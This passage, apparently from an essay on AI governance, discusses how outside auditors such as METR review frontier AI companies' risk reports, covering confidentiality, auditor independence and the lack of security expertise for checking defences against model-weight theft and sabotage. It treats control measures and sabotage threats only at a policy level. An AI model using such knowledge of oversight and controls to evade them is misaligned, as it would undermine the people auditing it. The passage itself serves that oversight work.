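Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to auditing structural limits than to auditing runtime controls. A company can publish the share of attacks that its classifiers block without helping attackers much, but a detailed account of how it guards its weights would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. For Heron, the public summary could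 list each structural step, the general type of control behind it, and whether the auditor found the evidence sufficient.

The public then has to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, but it wants companies to control only redactions in future. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. It also let the May review be published, though it was unfavourable. This is decent evidence that Anthropic has not used the veto to suppress criticism, but another company might, and readers cannot properly evaluate a set of reviews if the company under review can remove the worst ones.

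Anthropic also has considerable control over whether a review happens. Its scaling policy, as quoted by thezvi, promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review but had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thezvi thinks it should at least do so next time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay the auditor, which would address the problem Common Criteria has with its laboratories.

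A lack of expertise is harder to fix with rules. METR acknowledges that it lacks the relevant expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Preventing weight theft is mostly a matter of ordinary computer security, and so is much of preventing sabotage. The published reviews are therefore weakest on the branches where runtime controls can't help, though this is no criticism of METR's work on how AI models behave. The December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that qualified security assessors exist, but the public knows about those reviews only through press reports.

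Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation knows enough. If Heron's company could afford only one more outside reviewer, it should choose a specialist in network intrusion over a second team of model evaluators. Theft makes up the largest part of Heron's estimated risk, and a model evaluator would be poorly qualified to check that part of the estimate.
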